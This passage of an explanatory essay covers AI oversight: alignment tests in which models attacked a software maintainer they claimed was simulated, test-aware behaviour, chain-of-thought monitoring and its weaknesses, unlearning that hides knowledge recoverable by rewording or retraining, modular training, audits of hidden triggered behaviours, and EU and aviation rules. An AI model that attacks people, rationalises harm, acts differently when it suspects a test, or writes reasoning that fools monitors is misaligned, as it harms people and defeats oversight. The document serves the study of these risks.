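Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but it is much less reassuring for GPT-5.5, which sometimes prepared an attack and stopped mostly because something was in the way. With fewer obstacles, its rate could be well above zero.

The improvement in the Claude models after Mythos 5 is also hard to interpret. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but far more often in the newer models' reasoning. The newer models may behave better in general, or only when a situation looks like a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often in a real network than in the test, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated.

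In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### Reading the chain of thought

The researchers knew about these suspicions mostly because the models had written them down. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, a person or another model reads the written reasoning for signs of trouble. A monitor that reads a plan before the software carries it out can sometimes predict a single action, which test statistics can't do.

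The text is informative partly because it is part of the model's computation. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that this changes the black-box problem but does not guarantee a view of how a model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading laboratories and institutes called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

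Monitoring has worked well in some tests. In a March 2025 study by OpenAI, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its attempts to cheat on programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. The study also found that if developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may keep cheating while the reasoning becomes less informative. Many researchers therefore advise against such penalties.

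Other experiments measured how *faithful* the reasoning is, meaning how well it reflects what led to the answer. Anthropic researchers gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a note that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning did so in 39%.

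Models could easily use those hints without writing out any reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later used hints that took several steps to decode, and the models' written reasoning nearly always revealed them. Reading the chain of thought is therefore most useful for detecting plans that a model can't work out without writing, and it can easily miss a simple influence or a bias.

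OpenAI has since built a broader set of tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes three types. The first changes something in the model's situation and checks whether a monitor can find the effect of the change in the model's reasoning. The second checks whether a monitor can tell how the model solved a problem. The third checks whether a monitor can tell if the model's result has some property, such as a deliberate flaw. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that across 13 such evaluations, longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

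The AISI investigation found that when a model attacked, its reasoning explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found were for the maintainer being simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

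A monitor will let an action through if it accepts the model's argument for it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify what it did. To catch such actions, a monitor has to check the argument against the facts, which takes more work than looking for signs of bad intent.

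### Models that write less of their reasoning down

The written reasoning is also becoming less complete. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on OpenAI's findings, reports that chain-of-thought monitoring is substantially less effective for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team cited a similar trend in newer models when it changed its priorities in December 2026.

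OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater general ability. Another possible cause is its architecture, which uses *recurrent depth*, meaning that it runs some layers repeatedly and can therefore do more steps before it writes anything. OpenAI rules this out, and also denies that it put any direct pressure on the reasoning text during training. The essay agrees that ability explains much of the decline, but adds that newer training data may contain many descriptions of how laboratories monitor their models, a possibility OpenAI did not consider.

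If the training data are partly responsible for the decline, developers may be able to slow it by filtering the data. If greater ability is the only cause, each better model will be harder to monitor than the last, and according to the essay, the method would then be unlikely to survive another year without active work to improve it.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, proposes a way to track the change. METR already measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete, and has found that this length doubles every few months. Ward and colleagues apply the same measure to tasks that models complete without any written reasoning. The longer those tasks are, the more planning a model could do before a monitor had anything to read. Such models might also be harder to understand because their reasoning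 would no longer have to be text like the human writing they learned from.

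## What operators and auditors can do with each design

Nobody can predict everything a large network will do, but its operators can still trace its mistakes, remove some of its abilities and limit its actions. Regulators can demand evidence about it before anyone uses it. How well these measures work depends on the design.

### Tracing a decision to its cause

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who described their finances in a letter. If a clerk typed the figures into the bank's rule-based program, an auditor can see in the log that the application failed rule 2 because the debt ratio was 45%. The letter gives 35%, so a typing mistake caused the refusal.

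In a modular version, a language model reads the letter and passes a record to the rules. If the record shows 45%, the engineer knows that the language model misread the letter, though not why. The bank can still correct the record, run the rules again and approve the loan.

A single network that turns the letter straight into a decision leaves no such record. As with an end-to-end car, engineers can change the input and run the network again. If deleting a sentence about a divorce turns the refusal into an approval, they know the sentence mattered, but not why. A chain of thought might help, but as the experiments with hints showed, it can leave out what influenced the answer.

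### Deleting a component and unlearning a topic

If MYCIN's designers had deleted RULE060, the program would have lost that rule's list of drugs for bacteroides. They could then have searched the other rules to make sure none contained another such list. In a modular assembly, deleting a component removes an ability only if no other component has it. Operators could drop the service that designs molecules from Drexler's drug project, but if the remaining services all run on one general language model, any of them could probably still design molecules.

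A single network has no component to delete, so developers try *unlearning*, which means training the network further to make it worse at a chosen topic. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the error on text about the topic. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the network's activations on such text in a random direction while limiting changes to its activations on other text.

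In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic's Fellows programme published a closer check of such methods. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The researchers gave 1,987 multiple-choice questions about hacking to 23 models that had gone through unlearning. Some models picked the right letter only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

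Some methods hid the knowledge by making text about cybersecurity act as a trigger that disrupted the model's internal computation. Others, including gradient ascent, let the answer form in the earlier layers and suppressed it just before the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again.

Hiding knowledge still has some value while a company runs the model on its own servers, where it can also filter questions and answers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on other deleted facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its original level, so most of them must have remained in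 the weights.

Attackers can sometimes recover supposedly forgotten facts without retraining the model. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft study in which researchers did this by rewording questions and using strategic prompts. They succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures more generally that unlearning suppresses the output but leaves the knowledge in the network's internal representations.

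### Training a network so that part of it can be deleted

Developers can avoid the problem by removing a topic from the training text. But a developer who wants to offer virology only to vetted laboratories then has to train two networks. Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that caught 98% of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of what it removed was harmless.

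*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where a network stores what it learns. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Shilov and colleagues instead reserve a small share of the weights for one topic and train as follows:

1. When a text is about the topic, they calculate the usual corrections but apply them only to the reserved weights.
2. On some of the other text, they switch the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
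3. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They tested this on a network with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the topic. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. After the deletion, the network needed 350 steps of retraining to bring its knowledge of biology back to normal. A network that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects also needed 350 steps, while one treated with RMU needed only 50. The method required about 5% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

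The method also tolerates labelling mistakes well. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, so nothing restricted learning from that text to the reserved weights. After they deleted those weights, the network performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary network would after training on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in Spanish, they seem to receive most of the corrections from unlabelled Spanish text too.

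Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once with GRAM, a method that gives each topic its own module. One training run with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp produces 16 versions of a network, because the operator can switch each module on or off. Each module adds about 10% to the network's neuron layers. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its topic out of the training text, and the network resisted retraining about as well. These results held for networks of up to 5 billion weights, the largest size they tried. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

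Developers have to use these methods from the start of training, but Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on an existing mixture of experts. They find the experts that hazardous text uses much more than ordinary text does, and add copies of them to the network. Hazardous text then trains only the copies and ordinary text trains only the originals, while the router learns to keep the two kinds of text apart. People therefore choose what the copies specialize in, which they don't do for ordinary experts. Finally, they delete the copies and apply a little RMU to the remaining network.

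On one Qwen model, deleting the copies lowered the score on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues also tested what happens when developers train a model further for ordinary purposes. The hazardous score rose from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best rival method, close to the original model's 83.2%, and from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX. REX reattaches the copies for this training and deletes them again afterwards, so the result is useful to developers but doesn't show how well the public version would resist retraining by an outsider.

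All these methods have limits. Much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines is also useful for making weapons, so deleting a virology module removes knowledge needed for both. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still paste the missing information into the prompt. Developers also need text they can label by topic, and it's hard to see what text they would label to remove a tendency such as Mythos 5's willingness to attack a stranger's software project.

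### Restricting what a system may do

Operators can also leave an ability in place and limit what the system does with it. The computer security principle of *least privilege*, which Roland and colleagues trace to 1975, holds that each user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. For instance, a bank's agent for answering letters needs to read the application and draft a reply, but doesn't need to move money.

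Such a rule doesn't make the agent's choices predictable. If the agent can choose among ten kinds of action at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Forbidding payments leaves nine kinds and 9²⁰ sequences, or about 12 billion billion. The bank knows that none of these contains a payment, but it has hardly any better idea of which one the agent will choose. But the limit holds even if the bank is completely wrong about how the agent reasons.

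The limit covers only what the software around the model can recognise and block. An agent that can't make payments could still email an employee asking them to make one, so the bank has to consider what people and other programs will do with the agent's output. Restrictions also make an agent less useful. Mythos 5 could attack real people in July only because the test gave it internet access, but a coding agent without that access can't look up documentation online.

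A rule-based program needs less of this protection, because the bank can often prove from the program itself that a limit holds, such as no automatic approvals above a 40% debt ratio. In a modular assembly, the bank can give each part separate permissions. It can deny payment access to the model that reads strangers' letters, which might contain instructions meant to mislead it. A single agent that reads the letters and makes the payments needs both permissions at once. The bank can avoid this by running the same network in two sessions with different permissions, which makes the system modular even though the network isn't.

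### What auditors can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a system's outputs. With internal access, auditors can examine weights and activations, retrain the model and search more effectively for inputs that make it fail. Development records, such as the training data and the company's own test results, help them work out what to test.

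The design also affects what each kind of access reveals. In the table's hypothetical example, someone has secretly set a lending system to approve a friend's applications, but only in 2027.

| Access | Rule-based program | Modular assembly of networks | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The auditor has to test the right name and date | The same | The same |
| Internal access | The auditor can read the rule | The auditor can test each part separately to find the one responsible | The auditor may find neurons that respond to the name or the date |
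| Development records | The change log may show who added the rule | The training data for one part may contain the examples | The examples may be somewhere in all the training data |

To an auditor who sees only outputs, a secret rule list is as much a black box as a neural network. Internal access helps much more with the rule list, because the auditor can read even the rules that have never applied to a case.

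Shone and Dunlap measured how much access to a network's internals helps an auditor. According to 凤凰网, they collected 58 models with hidden behaviours and 10 without, and had Claude Opus 5.5 audit them without knowing what each had learned. It correctly identified 40% of the hidden behaviours from the outputs alone, 61% when it could also push a model further in the directions in which the extra training had changed it most, and 75% when it could read the neurons as well. One model would talk about Israeli food only in 2027. The test prompts never mentioned that year, so the outputs did not reveal the behaviour, but the auditor found it in all three attempts when it could read the neurons.

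Even the best-equipped auditor missed a quarter of the hidden behaviours. It also used the directions of change, and finding those requires a copy of the model from before the extra training, which many outside auditors don't have.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to outputs as the minimum for a useful audit, because outputs provide evidence about the actual system and an auditor can query an AI as often as necessary. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which isn't true of a model that recognises tests. Some evaluators already see more than final answers. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, could read Mythos 5's written reasoning when investigating the July attacks.

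### What the European Commission may inspect

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, according to its own *Article 92* page. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can use this power when a company has supplied insufficient information, or when the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk.

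The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They may ask for as much access as any of the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings end if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the law.

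These powers cover most of what Casper and colleagues asked for. The power to change the system's state could be especially useful, because inspectors could use it to suppress a model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company built a general AI from written rules, inspectors could find its policy in the source code. A language model's source code mostly describes how to train and run it, so even with access to the weights, inspectors would depend on interpretability tools that are still unreliable.

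### Certifying software for aircraft

Aviation regulators want evidence before anyone uses a system, and their rules developed around written code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A requirement might be to sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. An inspector can trace it to a particular comparison in the code. The inspector can also check which requirement any line of code serves, which helps to find functions that nobody asked for.

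For the most critical software, tests also have to show that each condition affects the result by itself. Three tests are enough for the landing-gear warning:

| Below 500 feet | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

The first two rows differ only in the gear, and the first and third only in the height, so each condition clearly matters.

The same approach reveals very little about a network. Two test applicants would be enough to run every branch in the program for the bank's two-neuron network. One has no debt and twenty-year-old accounts, and the other has used 90% of their credit and has new accounts. The network approves the first and refuses the second, as expected. Neither test shows that the network also approves someone who has used 80% of their credit if their accounts are old enough. That policy is in the weights, and no single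 line of code or requirement corresponds to it.

Testing can't easily show that a neural network is safe enough for aircraft. Aviation rules generally aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. To support that figure with 95% confidence from its record alone, a network would need three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take 82 years to log those hours.

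EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has therefore been developing what it calls *learning assurance*. NASA slides from 2021 on EASA's first guidelines list the main challenges, including how to cover the learning process and how to manage the data. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* refers to a "W-shaped" process for learned components, in which developers check the data, the training and the trained model, then check the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft. An inspector can trace a requirement to the data and tests that support it, but still not to particular weights.

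In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work. Aviacion al Dia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover systems trained with or without labelled examples and prepare for rules on AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

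With a modular design, developers can also write a small monitor in ordinary code, certify it under the existing rules, and let it overrule the network, much like the backup controller in Ammann's plan. The regulator then needs less evidence about the network, as long as the monitor can detect danger in time and always has a safe alternative.

None of these rules requires or forbids a particular architecture. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, and mentions training on large amounts of data only as one case. DO-178C doesn't ban neural networks, but its requirement for traceable code strongly favours hand-written programs in practice. EASA's proposal would reduce that advantage by giving learned components their own route to approval.
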